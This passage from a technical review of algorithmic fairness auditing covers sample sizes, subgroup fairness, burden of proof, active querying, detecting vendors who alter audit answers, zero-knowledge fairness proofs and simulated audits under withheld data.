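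The number of cases needed rises steeply as the gap between groups gets smaller. In an income-prediction model that Singh and colleagues trained on US Census survey data, 855 records were enough to detect a gap of 0.09 in selection rates between white and Black people. Detecting a gap of 0.03 in true negative rates, the share of low earners whom the model correctly identified, required 6,540 records. To use the formula, the auditor first needs rough estimates of each group's rates, from a small pilot study or an earlier audit.

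### Small and overlapping groups

The figure of 855 is for an auditor who can choose nearly equal numbers of people from the two groups. Black people made up only 7 per cent of the census records, so a simple random sample would need more than 3,000 people, calculated by the same method.

The smaller group largely determines the margin. If only 200 of the employer's 2,000 applicants belonged to Group B, the margin on the selection gap would be 0.068 instead of 0.042. Even an unlimited supply of applications from Group A would reduce it only to 0.065.

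Groups defined by several characteristics are smaller still. Suppose half of Group B's 1,000 applicants are women, half of those women are over 40, and a tenth of the women over 40 have a disability. That leaves 25 people, of whom perhaps 10 are qualified. A different decision about one of those 10 would change the group's true positive rate by 10 percentage points. The formula above is also unreliable for numbers this small, which is one reason researchers simulate small audits.

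Each additional comparison also adds another chance of a false alarm. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons on a perfectly fair model, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Cen and Alur warn that the problem gets worse when auditors don't fix the number of tests in advance. An auditor can keep the overall risk at 5 per cent by allowing only a 0.25 per cent risk in each comparison, but would then need about 2.4 times as many records to keep the same margin of error.

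Auditors can't skip the smaller groups, though. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a model that selects only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the model selects half of each race and half of each sex, so it looks fair on either attribute alone even though it never selects a Black woman or a white man.

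Real models can have milder versions of this problem. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common fairness methods, including reweighting and post-processing, often equalised results for single attributes in later experiments but left substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

### Why searching every subgroup is hard

With d yes-or-no attributes, there are at least 2ᵈ combinations to check, so 18 attributes give more than 260,000. Kearns and colleagues argue that the amount of data is not the main obstacle, because the number of records needed grows only in proportion to d. Their measure of unfairness makes this possible by giving less weight to small groups. For a subgroup g, Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

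Violation = Pr(g) × |Pr(D = 1 | g) − Pr(D = 1)|

In the example of race and sex, Black women are a quarter of the population, and their selection rate is 0 instead of 0.5, so the violation is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. But in the employer's data, even if the model rejected all 25 older disabled women in Group B, the violation would be only 0.0125 × 0.36 = 0.0045. An auditor who tolerated violations of up to 0.01 would therefore approve that model.

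The harder problem is computation. To see why, suppose a model selects half of all applicants, and someone tries to predict its decisions by guessing "rejected" for everyone in g and "selected" for everyone else. If the model selects members of g less often than average, then:

Accuracy of the guesses = ½ + 2 × violation

For Black women, this gives 0.75. The subgroup with the largest violation therefore also best predicts the model's decisions. Finding a rule that predicts better than chance, without assuming that any available rule is perfect, is called weak agnostic learning. Kearns and colleagues prove that checking all subgroups is computationally equivalent to this problem, which is hard in the worst case even when the rules are simple combinations such as "female and over 40".

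Finding the largest fairness violation can be hard even when the data is well-behaved. Huang and Juba consider groups defined by whether a weighted sum of attributes is above zero, where the attributes follow independent bell curves. They prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a subgroup with nearly the largest violation, provided that Learning With Errors is as hard as cryptographers believe. This is the problem of distinguishing slightly wrong equations with a hidden solution from random numbers. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proves similar limits for a broader class of groups, but offers an approximate method for data with a particular distribution.

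These are worst-case results, and ordinary learning algorithms often do well on problems that are hard in theory. An auditor can train such an algorithm to predict the vendor's decisions from protected attributes alone. If it succeeds, its rule describes a group that the model treats differently. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression in this way on crime data with 18 protected attributes, and trained models with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large set of subgroups. A disadvantaged group may still exist even if the search finds nothing.

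For the employer, having too few applicants is a bigger problem than the amount of computation. Five racial categories, two sexes, two age bands and two disability statuses make 40 combinations, which a computer can check instantly. But 2,000 applications provide an average of only 50 people per combination.

### Who has to prove what

Because an estimate has a margin of error, an auditor needs a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough. Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and abandons it only if the data would be unlikely were it true. The presumption can favour either side:

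Presumption of compliance: the true gap is no larger than the tolerated gap

Presumption of non-compliance: the true gap is larger than the tolerated gap

Suppose a regulator allows Group A's selection rate to exceed Group B's by at most 0.05 and accepts a 5 per cent risk of wrongly abandoning the presumption. The measured gap must then differ from 0.05 by at least 1.645 standard errors to change the outcome. The table shows the results, using the standard error from the running example.

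| People per group | If presumed compliant, the model fails only when the measured gap is above | If presumed non-compliant, the model passes only when the measured gap is below |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.129 | −0.029 |
| 1,000 | 0.085 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.061 | 0.039 |

With 1,000 people per group, the example's gap of 0.08 passes under the presumption of compliance but fails under the presumption of non-compliance. With 200 per group and a presumption of non-compliance, a model would fail even if it selected both groups at the same rate in the audit set. The audit set would need about 500 people per group for such a model to pass.

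Who benefits from a lack of data therefore depends on what the law presumes. If it presumes compliance, the auditor must prove unfairness, and a vendor or employer has a reason to release as few records as possible. A presumption of non-compliance gives them a reason to provide enough records to clear the model. Singh and colleagues recommend that external audits presume fairness, so that a finding against the model is convincing. They suggest that internal auditors may prefer to presume unfairness, so that they can conclude the model is fair.

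New York City's hiring rules call for enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but don't specify the null hypothesis. Cen and Alur point out that a test can reject its null hypothesis but never confirm it. If the null hypothesis is that a model is fair, and the model really is fair, no amount of data will reliably produce a significant result.

In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) prefer to report a range of plausible values instead of a pass or fail, because a verdict can depend heavily on the chosen threshold. A regulator could then declare a violation only if the whole range lay above the legal limit. The example's range of 0.038 to 0.122 includes the limit of 0.05, so the regulator would not declare a violation. The rule would still favour the vendor when data are scarce, but the width of the range would show the scarcity.

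### Choosing queries to save effort

So far, the auditor has sent the model a random sample of applications. In active auditing, the auditor instead uses earlier answers to choose each new query. This helps when a vendor charges for each answer or limits the number of answers.

Choosing queries actively doesn't help when the auditor has too few people's records. To reduce the margin of error on the selection gap to 0.02, the employer would need about 4,400 applications from each group. Once the model has scored all 2,000 applications the employer has, choosing queries better can't remove the uncertainty about whether those applicants represent future ones. Active methods also assume that the answers come from the model the vendor sells, unless they include specific safeguards.

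Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, study how few queries an auditor needs to estimate the demographic parity gap to within ε. Random sampling requires a number of queries proportional to 1/ε². Their method assumes that the auditor knows what type of model the vendor uses and has a practically unlimited supply of applicants' records, including group membership but not outcomes.

The auditor considers every model of the known type that agrees with all the answers so far, and calculates the largest and smallest fairness gaps among them. If these differ by no more than 2ε, their midpoint must be within ε of the true gap, and the audit can stop. Otherwise, the auditor sends the query that leaves the fewest further queries to make if the less helpful answer comes back. No deterministic method can guarantee this accuracy with fewer queries in the worst case, but finding the best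 query takes too much computation.

Yan and Zhang therefore offer a more practical version, in which the auditor starts with a guess at the vendor's model. The auditor then chooses a set of test applications so that any model that agrees with the guess on all of them must have nearly the same gap. If the vendor's model gives the predicted answers, the audit is finished. Otherwise, the auditor uses the wrong predictions to improve the guess and repeats the process. With high probability, the final estimate is within ε of the truth. The auditor must be able to train many models.

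An auditor can need far fewer queries for a linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cutoff. If the features in each group follow a bell curve, the auditor can change one feature at a time, repeatedly halving the search range to find where the decision flips. For ten features and an error of 0.01, Yan and Zhang's formulas imply roughly 550 queries. Random sampling would need about 35,000 for a 95 per cent margin of that size at the example's selection rates. But some of the 550 queries would describe applicants thousands of standard deviations from the average, and a real product might reject such inputs.

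The advantage can disappear for very flexible models. Yan and Zhang prove that when a type of model can fit far more than 1/ε² arbitrary answers, in some cases no method does much better than random sampling. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for audits that must also guard against the vendor switching models afterwards (*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, 2024). Yan and Zhang's experiments used a simple model, two small datasets and at most 120 queries. One of the two active methods tested generally gave a smaller average error than random sampling.

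Hartmann and colleagues adapted the idea to large language models with a method called BAFA. It estimates whether a model ranks people less accurately in one group than in another. The measure is the difference between the groups in the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

BAFA begins with a small sample that represents both groups. It then trains two copies of BERT, a much smaller language model, to approximately reproduce the audited model's scores on that sample. It trains one copy to make the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other to make it as small as possible, and the two gaps form a range. BAFA then queries the audited model on the texts where the copies disagree most, retrains both copies, and repeats until the range is narrow enough.

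The researchers tested BAFA on a toxic-comment detector that they had deliberately biased, and on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini, which had to identify people's occupations from short biographies. They compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws cases at random from each group in fixed proportions.

| Audited model | Average error reached | Queries with BAFA | Queries with stratified sampling |
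|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-comment detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Toxic-comment detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |

These figures show when the average error over 20 runs fell below the target, which the researchers could tell only because they knew the true gap. A real auditor would have to rely on BAFA's range, which has no formal guarantee when the copies imitate the model poorly. The range contained the true gap at least 95 per cent of the time for the comment detector, but only 33 to 37 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Its average miss was less than 0.01, but the true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045.

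BAFA also needs the person's group and the correct outcome for every case in the pool it chooses from, which held about 50,000 texts in each test, so it reduces the number of queries but not the work of labelling. The repeated training also takes a lot of computing power, which Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge is a problem for the independent auditors they want to help.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents ALeBi, a method that aims to estimate fairness without imitating the model. It queries the model on combinations of people from different groups and learns a rule, called a bias probe, that compares how the model treats them. It uses what it has learned to choose new combinations, then estimates the largest difference in average decisions between any two groups. It needs a pool of records with group membership, but no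 recorded outcomes.

The method's guarantee depends on how flexible the comparison rules are, which a number called the Daniely-Shwartz dimension, or DS, measures. For an error of ε and a probability of failure of δ, the number of queries is at most proportional to:

n = [DS + log(4/δ)] ÷ ε

Ignoring constant factors, n is about 1,440 when DS = 10, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, compared with 1/ε² = 10,000 for random sampling. This part of the guarantee beats random sampling only when DS is below roughly 1/ε, or 100 here. The full guarantee can be better if the rules can single out only a few combinations of people independently. Ajarra and Basu also prove that any such audit needs a minimum number of queries, which rises with the same measures of flexibility.

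A bias probe can also show where in the data the disparities are largest, for example among applicants with career breaks, which a single overall gap can't do. It may make vendors more willing to cooperate, because it can estimate fairness without fully revealing their model. Ajarra and Basu prove that choosing a limited set of comparisons that would fully identify the model is computationally hard, and in their experiments several models still fit the answers after the fairness estimate was accurate.

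## Confirming that the tested model is the one deployed

A fairness estimate describes the tested model with the settings it had at the time. The model running when applicants apply can differ for ordinary reasons, and even a small difference may change the result.

### Ordinary reasons for a mismatch

Vendors update their models. Suppose the vendor in the running example retrains on newer records, and the new version accepts 30 more people from Group A and 30 fewer from Group B. It still selects 720 of the 2,000 applicants, so the employer's interview schedule looks the same. But the selection rates are now 0.43 and 0.29, and the impact ratio has fallen from 0.80 to 0.67. Updates can also come without warning. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice while researchers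 were studying its effect on political polarisation in 2020.

The employer's own settings matter too. Suppose the product lets customers add requirements, and after the test the employer decides to reject anyone with a career break of more than a year. If this removes 10 of the people selected from Group A and 70 of those selected from Group B, the impact ratio drops to 0.64, although the vendor's model hasn't changed at all. (Customer settings also matter in the lawsuit that a job applicant brought against Workday, a hiring-software company.)

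Moving the cutoff can have a similar effect. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and the employer raises the cutoff until it selects only 10 per cent of Group A, it will select about 6.7 per cent of Group B. The gap in selection rates shrinks from 0.08 to about 0.03, but the impact ratio falls to 0.67.

An auditor can record the model's version, settings and cutoff, and test the whole process that leads to a decision instead of the model alone. The auditor can also keep the test applications and resend some of them later. If an update changed 60 of the 2,000 decisions, resending 100 randomly chosen applications would reveal at least one change about 95 per cent of the time. This works only if an unchanged product always gives the same answer to the same application, which some language models don't. To find out whether a change has made the model less fair, the auditor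 has to repeat the full test, which takes less work the second time because the applications already have their group and outcome labels.

### What the answers alone can guarantee

A vendor could also give an auditor different answers from those its product gives in live use. The usual margin of error does not account for this, because it assumes that the same model makes decisions about everyone, whether or not they were in the audit set. Without that assumption, the auditor knows only the answers it received and must consider every model that would have given them.

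Yan and Zhang use this set of models to save queries. Godinot and colleagues use it to measure how much an audit leaves open: they take the two models in the set whose demographic parity gaps differ most, and calculate the difference. They assume that the vendor discloses what type of model it uses, and that anyone who repeats an audit query later gets the same answer. If that type of model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, then:

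Range of possible gaps = 2 − (share of Group A tested + share of Group B tested)

Suppose the employer expects 10,000 applicants from each group and the auditor tests 1,000 of each. The range of possible overall gaps has width 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8. The tested applicants had a gap of 0.08, but they are only a tenth of the total, so they add 0.008 to the overall gap. The untested 90% could add anything from −0.9 to 0.9, so the overall gap could be anywhere from −0.892 to 0.908. The ordinary calculation, which assumes the vendor uses one model throughout, gave a range of 0.038 to 0.122.

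The formula depends on how many people the auditor tests, but not on which ones. With such a flexible model, the auditor can't use the answer about one applicant to predict the next, so no way of choosing queries works better than random sampling. The same is true if the auditor doesn't know the type of model. Godinot and colleagues prove a similar result for models that can fit any labels in their training data and still predict well on new cases, as many modern models can.

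Godinot and colleagues also tried 500 configurations of four common types of model on three datasets, each time testing a tenth of the records. On the two larger datasets, the gap could change little after the audit with linear models and simple neural networks. With tree-based models, the range of possible gaps came close to its maximum of 2 on the Adult income data and on a small dataset of students, though it was narrower on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. This is awkward for auditors because gradient-boosted trees also performed best on census data in Cruz and Hardt's experiment. Godinot and colleagues hope their results will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access.

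### Checking the answers against other evidence

An auditor who knows something about the right answers can do better. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) considers an auditor that has its own labelled dataset. The auditor checks whether the model's answers have an acceptable fairness gap and whether they match the labels about as well as a competent model's would. Answers that look fair but contain too many errors are suspicious.

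The method rests on two assumptions. An honest vendor's model must make fewer errors on the dataset than the auditor's threshold allows, or the auditor will accuse honest vendors. And the dataset must be private: the researchers prove that a dataset known to the vendor gives no protection. The guarantee is then a probability of detection, which the auditor can calculate in advance if it treats all plausible models as equally likely. It depends on the number of queries and on this ratio:

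Distance from the auditor's labels to the nearest set of answers with no gap ÷ error threshold

If the labels themselves show no gap, the ratio is 0 and the method detects nothing. As the ratio approaches 1, detection becomes certain.

The difficulty in practice is setting a strict enough threshold. The running example's model disagrees with the recruiters' panel on 20 per cent of applicants, so an auditor would have to tolerate at least that many errors, which leaves plenty of room for altered answers. In simulations with up to 5,000 queries, the unfairness that could escape detection fell to zero in only one of four settings, predicting whether a person in a photograph was smiling. That is an easy task, so good models make few errors and the auditor can set a strict threshold. The other three settings included predicting employment from census data, which is probably more like hiring than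 spotting a smile is.

A second source of answers may be more useful. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor with only one source can't distinguish altered answers that pass the fairness test from a fair model's answers. They therefore compare the vendor's audit interface with a source that shows how the product behaves for ordinary users. Researchers who made such a comparison during the 2024 European Parliament elections found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and what the public saw.

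The two sources often don't match perfectly even when everyone is honest. For example, the audit interface may record each applicant's sex while the public one shows only a name. The auditor then has to guess sex from the name, estimate how often those guesses are wrong, and check whether there are more mismatches than wrong guesses would explain. In the researchers' test, guesses from French first names were right 94.2 per cent of the time, so 127 comparisons should produce about seven mismatches from wrong guesses alone. The auditor must get this error rate from independent data, and the vendor must not be able to tailor the second source to the auditor.

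In a simulation using the Adult data, a budget of 750 queries, including 127 comparisons, was enough to detect altered answers 70 per cent of the time. Detection reached 100 per cent with about 340 comparisons, but that left fewer queries for measuring fairness. The simulated model was extremely unfair, with an impact ratio of 0.24, so a vendor would have had to alter many answers to pass. Alterations would be harder to detect if the model were less unfair.

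An employer can check this more easily than an outside auditor because it has records of what the product decided about real applicants. It can have the auditor submit some of the same applications to the tested model and compare the answers directly, without guessing from names. A mismatch would prove only that something differed. The cause could be an update or a changed setting, which is another reason to record updates and settings.

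### Hiding the questions and pooling the answers

In the 2026 method from Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, the vendor answers the audit without knowing which answers the auditor will use. The vendor and the auditor first agree on a large pool of cases, and the vendor runs its model on all of them and locks in the answers. The auditor then looks up a random selection using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. The auditor calculates the fairness gap from that selection and never sees the other answers.

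This doesn't make altered answers impossible, since the vendor knows the whole pool. The guarantee is that a vendor would need to alter many more of them to be confident of passing, which gives the auditor a better chance of noticing. To notice, the auditor also needs some cases whose true answers it already knows from elsewhere. The researchers calculated the effect for a vendor trying to hide half of its model's unfairness, with 50 such cases:

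| Dataset and groups compared | Smaller group's share of the pool | Chance of detection, ordinary audit | Chance of detection, hidden questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, by sex | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The method helps most where the disparity is large and the groups are of similar size. It helps little with small groups, where changing a few answers is enough to move the selection rate. The pool must also resemble the people the product is used on. Each lookup takes about a millisecond in a table big enough for a million yes-or-no answers, so computing time is not much of an obstacle.

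*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different risk. A single employer or hospital often has too few records for a precise estimate, so several could pool their results. They would keep the records private and share only how many people they tested from each group and how many of those the model selected. But one of them might be working for the vendor and send false counts.

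In their method, the auditors test a fixed number of cases in each round and compare each participant's new counts with its earlier ones. If the new counts are S standard deviations from what the earlier ones predict, they get a weight of 1/(1 + S)², so counts three standard deviations off get a weight of 1/16. Comparing participants with each other instead would make an honest hospital with unusual patients look suspicious.

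The researchers tested the method on language models, with 20 honest auditors and up to 19 dishonest ones. When a model had to identify people's occupations from short biographies, the dishonest auditors made it look fair in 97 per cent of audits without the defence and 3 per cent of audits with it. The defence failed only for a model whose true gap, about 0.06, was close to the limit of 0.05. The method assumes that dishonest auditors don't coordinate with each other. It looks for counts that change over time, so it may offer less protection against counts that are wrong in the same way from the start. It also assumes that the vendor answers auditors just as it answers ordinary users, so it doesn't protect against a dishonest vendor.

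### Proving fairness without revealing the model

Cryptography can tie an audit to one model, if the vendor cooperates. The vendor first publishes a commitment, which is a short code computed from the model's parameters and a random number. Nobody can work out the parameters from the code, and the vendor can't later produce a different model that matches it. An updated model needs a new commitment, so customers can see that the old test no longer applies.

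The vendor then produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model meets some measure of fairness. Others can check this proof without learning anything else about the model. Finally, the vendor can attach a proof to each live decision showing that it came from the committed model. Without this last step, others could not tell whether the model that was proved fair is the one in use.

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, give each applicant a personal certificate. It concerns individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get the same decision. For an applicant x\* and a model f, the certificate contains a number ε such that:

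If distance(x, x\*) ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x\*)

Because the distance ignores protected attributes, a certificate with a large ε guarantees that the applicant would have got the same decision with a different race or sex, even if their other details had also been slightly different. To find ε, the system measures how far the applicant's details are from the nearest point where the decision would change. It repeats this for every combination of protected attributes and takes the smallest distance. To save time, it proves a lower bound on ε rather than the exact value.

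These certificates don't measure gaps between groups. A model that ignores sex but heavily penalises career breaks could give most applicants a good certificate and still select far fewer women than men. The experiments also used tiny networks, with two hidden layers of two to eight units. Even so, producing a certificate for a German credit dataset took 1.17 minutes on average. At that rate, certificates for 2,000 applicants would take 39 hours on one processor, although checking a certificate takes only seconds.

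A group measure can be proved by proving every answer the model gives on a test dataset and then calculating the gap, but this is very slow. *OATH* (2024) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the model's answers to real clients, and the sample size hardly grows with the number of clients. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that this cut the number of proofs from a million to 7,600. If those 7,600 clients were split evenly between the groups in the running example, the margin of error on the selection gap would be about 0.02. *OATH* works with any model that produces scores, but it needs an auditor to stay involved while the product is in use.

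Zhang and colleagues' own system doesn't run the model on anyone. It calculates an upper limit on the demographic parity gap from the model's parameters and two facts about each feature: the difference between the groups' averages, δ, and the furthest anyone is from their own group's average, Δ. For logistic regression, which adds up features multiplied by weights w and converts the total into a probability, the limit is:

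Gap ≤ ¼ × |sum of w × δ| + ½ × (sum of |w| × Δ)

This is much faster, as their figures for neural networks show:

| System | Parameters | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| OATH | 62,000 | About 4 days (estimate) |
| OATH | 42.5 million | 115 days (estimate) |
| FairZK | 808,000 | 3.5 seconds |
| FairZK | 25 million | 51 seconds |
| FairZK | 47 million | 343 seconds |

Much of the difference between FairZK and OATH in the table probably comes from FairZK's newer proof tools. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt OATH's approach with their own tools, it took 5.8 seconds for a small network trained on the Adult data, compared with 0.5 seconds for FairZK.

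More importantly, FairZK proves a much weaker statement. For a model with one feature, a weight of 1, group averages that differ by 0.5, and people up to 3 away from their group's average, the limit on the gap is ¼ × 0.5 + ½ × 3 = 1.625. No gap can be larger than 1, so this limit gives no information about the model's gap. On real data, the limit was 10.3 for a logistic regression model with a gap of 0.19, and over 2,000 for a neural network with a gap of 0.09.

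Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest using the limit as a score for comparing models with the same structure. In their tests, models with lower scores had smaller gaps, but the differences were not proportional. One neural network trained on the Adult data had a gap of 0.095 and a score of 57.0, while another had a gap of 0.007 and a score of 54.8. A buyer comparing those scores would be unlikely to guess that only one of the models was almost perfectly fair.

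Proof files range from 43.5 kilobytes for a FairProof certificate to about 1.2 gigabytes for the largest FairZK model, though other cryptographic tools could shrink the larger file. Producing proofs for large language models is still much harder. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters produced a given answer. At that speed, proving 7,600 answers would take 79 days.

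A vendor can also prove how it trained the model. It commits to the training data as well as the model, then proves that running a stated training procedure on that data produces that model. *Confidential-PROFITT* (2023) does this for decision trees, using a learning algorithm with fairness built in. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) also uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep the data and the model secret. Such a proof could show an employer that the vendor applied a fairness constraint, which the employer would otherwise have to take on trust. But a constraint that worked on the vendor's training data may not produce equal results for the employer's applicants, so the employer would still need to test the model.

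### Secure computation and secure hardware

Sometimes the auditor also has data it may not share, such as applicants' records. Secure computation lets the vendor and the auditor calculate a fairness measure together without the auditor seeing the model or the vendor seeing the records. *PrivFair* (2022) is a software library for such audits. Secure computation doesn't by itself show that the vendor supplied the model it sells, so the parties would still need a commitment. An auditor could also send encrypted applications and get encrypted answers back, so that the vendor never sees the applications. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues consider this impractical for now, partly because the calculations are slow and engineers often have to adapt the model first.

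Secure hardware avoids most of the heavy mathematics. The vendor runs the model in a protected part of a processor, which even the computer's owner can't inspect or alter, and the chip signs a statement identifying the software it ran. *Fairness Audit of Machine Learning Models with Confidential Computing* (2022) applies this idea. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the vendor, and the vendor has to run its product on machines with this kind of chip.

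All these methods depend on the vendor's cooperation. In 2025, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues described cryptographic checks as intrusive, technically restrictive and not yet adopted, although they were promoting their own alternative. A large buyer or a regulator might be able to insist on such checks, but a small employer probably couldn't.

### What a proof can't settle

These proofs don't show whether the data and labels were suitable. Zhang and colleagues point out that a proof about a model's answers on one dataset holds only for that dataset. Their system can use national census averages instead, but one employer's applicants may be quite different from the national population.

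Labels are a bigger problem. In the earlier illustration of label bias, a vendor could give a valid proof that Group B's true positive rate was 5 percentage points below Group A's, when the actual shortfall was 16. The proof would also remain valid after the employer added its rule about career breaks if the vendor had committed only to its model, even though the rule made the decisions much less equal.

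## Simulated audits with access and data withheld

Researchers disagree about whether black-box access, which lets an auditor query a model but not look inside it, is enough for an audit. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more. Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, but that auditors often don't need access to the whole process of building a model.

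Both papers, published in 2024, rely on reasoning and earlier research rather than new experiments. Researchers have since simulated audits of models whose true fairness gap they know. This lets them withhold data or access and measure the error in the auditor's estimate.

### The dispute over black-box access

Casper and colleagues point out that rare failures are easy to miss, because a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can test. A model can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still make decisions in a biased way. For example, a hiring product could select men and women at similar rates while penalising women who return from a career break, if something else in the model offsets the penalty. A vendor that knows the tests in advance can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

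Black-box tests also reveal little about causes. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that methods based on changing inputs, as paired tests do, often misidentify the causes of a decision. An auditor who has the parameters can calculate which small changes to an input would affect the output most, instead of trying changes at random. The vendor's records can reveal shortcuts, such as labels from an unrepresentative group of people. They can also show which problems the vendor has already found, so the auditor can look for others.

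Vendors worry that this access would leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities, and financial auditors work under confidentiality clauses. A vendor could host auditors on its own premises. It could also give them a mock model and mock data for developing tests, then run those tests on the real model and data. Casper and colleagues also warn that a weak audit can do harm by giving regulators and the public false confidence.

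Cen and Alur put more weight on evidence about the specific model people will use. The finished model's answers are direct evidence of what it does, but the same training data, code or design could have led to many different models. A black-box test also works the same way on any type of model, even after the vendor redesigns it, so a regulator could apply one standard test to many products. It costs less and reveals less of the vendor's intellectual property. Each further level of access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the product.

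Cen and Alur use New York City's hiring audits as their main example. An auditor can estimate the selection rates these audits require by sampling. Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access if the auditor has a suitable set of applicants.

They acknowledge that black-box tests can't show what a developer intended, whether it followed good practice, or how to correct a wrong decision about one person. But they are too optimistic when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice, because a vendor could give auditors different answers from those it gives customers. They later list protection against manipulation as future work.

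Both papers accept that some audits need more than black-box access. Casper and colleagues draw much of their evidence from image and language models, where auditors often search for a rare but harmful output, while Cen and Alur mainly discuss a law that compares averages. A single rare failure barely changes an average, so an auditor could measure the average well and still miss the failure.

### Measuring a gap with poor data

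Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits in which the auditor has no access to the model's internals and the data may be incomplete. They used real records of 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and real census survey responses from 221,702 low-income residents of New York State.

Acting as the vendor, the researchers trained a model on 70 per cent of each dataset. The parole model predicted who would reoffend within three years and was right 68 per cent of the time. The insurance model predicted who had public health insurance and was right 77 per cent of the time. The remaining records formed the audit sets, with about 7,750 people in the parole set and 66,500 in the insurance set. The researchers repeated the procedure with 100 random splits of the data.

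Both models had fairly small racial gaps. To simulate very unfair models, the researchers changed the group labels so that 95 per cent of the people with a positive prediction belonged to the disadvantaged group. They then gave the auditor one of three levels of access, each similar to what some real auditors have had:

- **Counts only:** a table showing how many right and wrong predictions the model made for each group.
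- **Records with answers:** each person's details, group and actual outcome, plus the model's predictions or the ability to query it.
- **Records without answers:** the same details, groups and outcomes, but no predictions and no way to query the model. The auditor knows the type of model and its settings, and trains a copy.

The researchers first calculated a 95 per cent range for each fairness measure from the complete audit set. They then made the data worse and counted how often the new estimates still fell inside that range. The table gives averages across both datasets, both sizes of gap and three fairness measures. The auditor has records with answers in every row except the last, where they have only counts.

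| Change to the audit data | Estimates still inside the original range |
|---|---|
| Only 30% of the records | 68% |
| Only 3% of the records | 22% |
| 1 of 18 features missing | 60% |
| 6 of 18 features missing | 26% |
| 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 72% |
| 20% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 6% |
| Synthetic records instead of real ones | 4–9%, depending on the generator |
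| Counts with strong privacy noise (ε = 0.05) | 84% |

This test is strict because the original range, based on 66,500 people, is narrow, so an estimate can fall outside it and still lead the auditor to the right conclusion. The researchers therefore also checked whether the auditor would find a gap that didn't exist, miss a real one, or identify the wrong group as disadvantaged.

Estimates from small samples were right on average but varied widely. In one case the true gap was −0.07, meaning the parole model disadvantaged Black people. But the estimates suggested that it disadvantaged white people in more than 10 per cent of samples of 1,000 people and a quarter of samples of 500.

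Those shares are surprisingly high, because the usual formula for sampling error implies that only about 1 per cent of samples of 1,000 would point to the wrong group for a model like this one. The simulation also retrained the model for every split, which adds variation, so the risk is probably lower for an auditor checking one fixed model. When the gap was large, samples very rarely pointed to the wrong group.

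A missing feature can change the model's outputs. Suppose the vendor's model uses gaps in employment, but the employer's old records leave them out. If the auditor runs the model on those records, the applicants' scores will differ from the ones they received when they applied.

Zaccour and colleagues removed features one at a time, starting with the least important. Estimates became unreliable after two or three removals for the insurance model, which drew on many features, and after five to seven for the parole model, which relied on a few strong ones. Losing a single important feature could mislead the auditor. For the very unfair models, missing features pushed the estimates towards zero, so the models looked fairer than they were. The simulation may exaggerate this effect, because the researchers tied the group labels to the original predictions, and any change in the predictions weakens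 that link.

An auditor can count records and see blank fields, but may not notice a missing feature if the vendor hasn't listed the features its model uses. The employer can avoid this problem by saving the model's answers when people apply, because removing a feature from the records later won't change the measured gap.

**Uneven missing values.** Disadvantaged groups often have more gaps in their records. To imitate this, the researchers deleted between 1 and 60 per cent of the values in the model's five most important features, but only for the disadvantaged group. The deletions created an apparent disparity when the model had treated the groups about equally, and hid part of the disparity when it was large.

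Some organisations propose giving auditors synthetic data, which are artificial records generated to resemble real ones. This was the least reliable option in the study. Records from PrivBayes, one of the four generators, suggested equal treatment however unfair the model was. Records from the other three showed some of the difference between fair and unfair models but understated the disparities. A likely reason is that generators reproduce the main patterns in a dataset but lose unusual cases, which are more likely to come from minorities. Zaccour and colleagues conclude that synthetic data should not replace real data in fairness checks.

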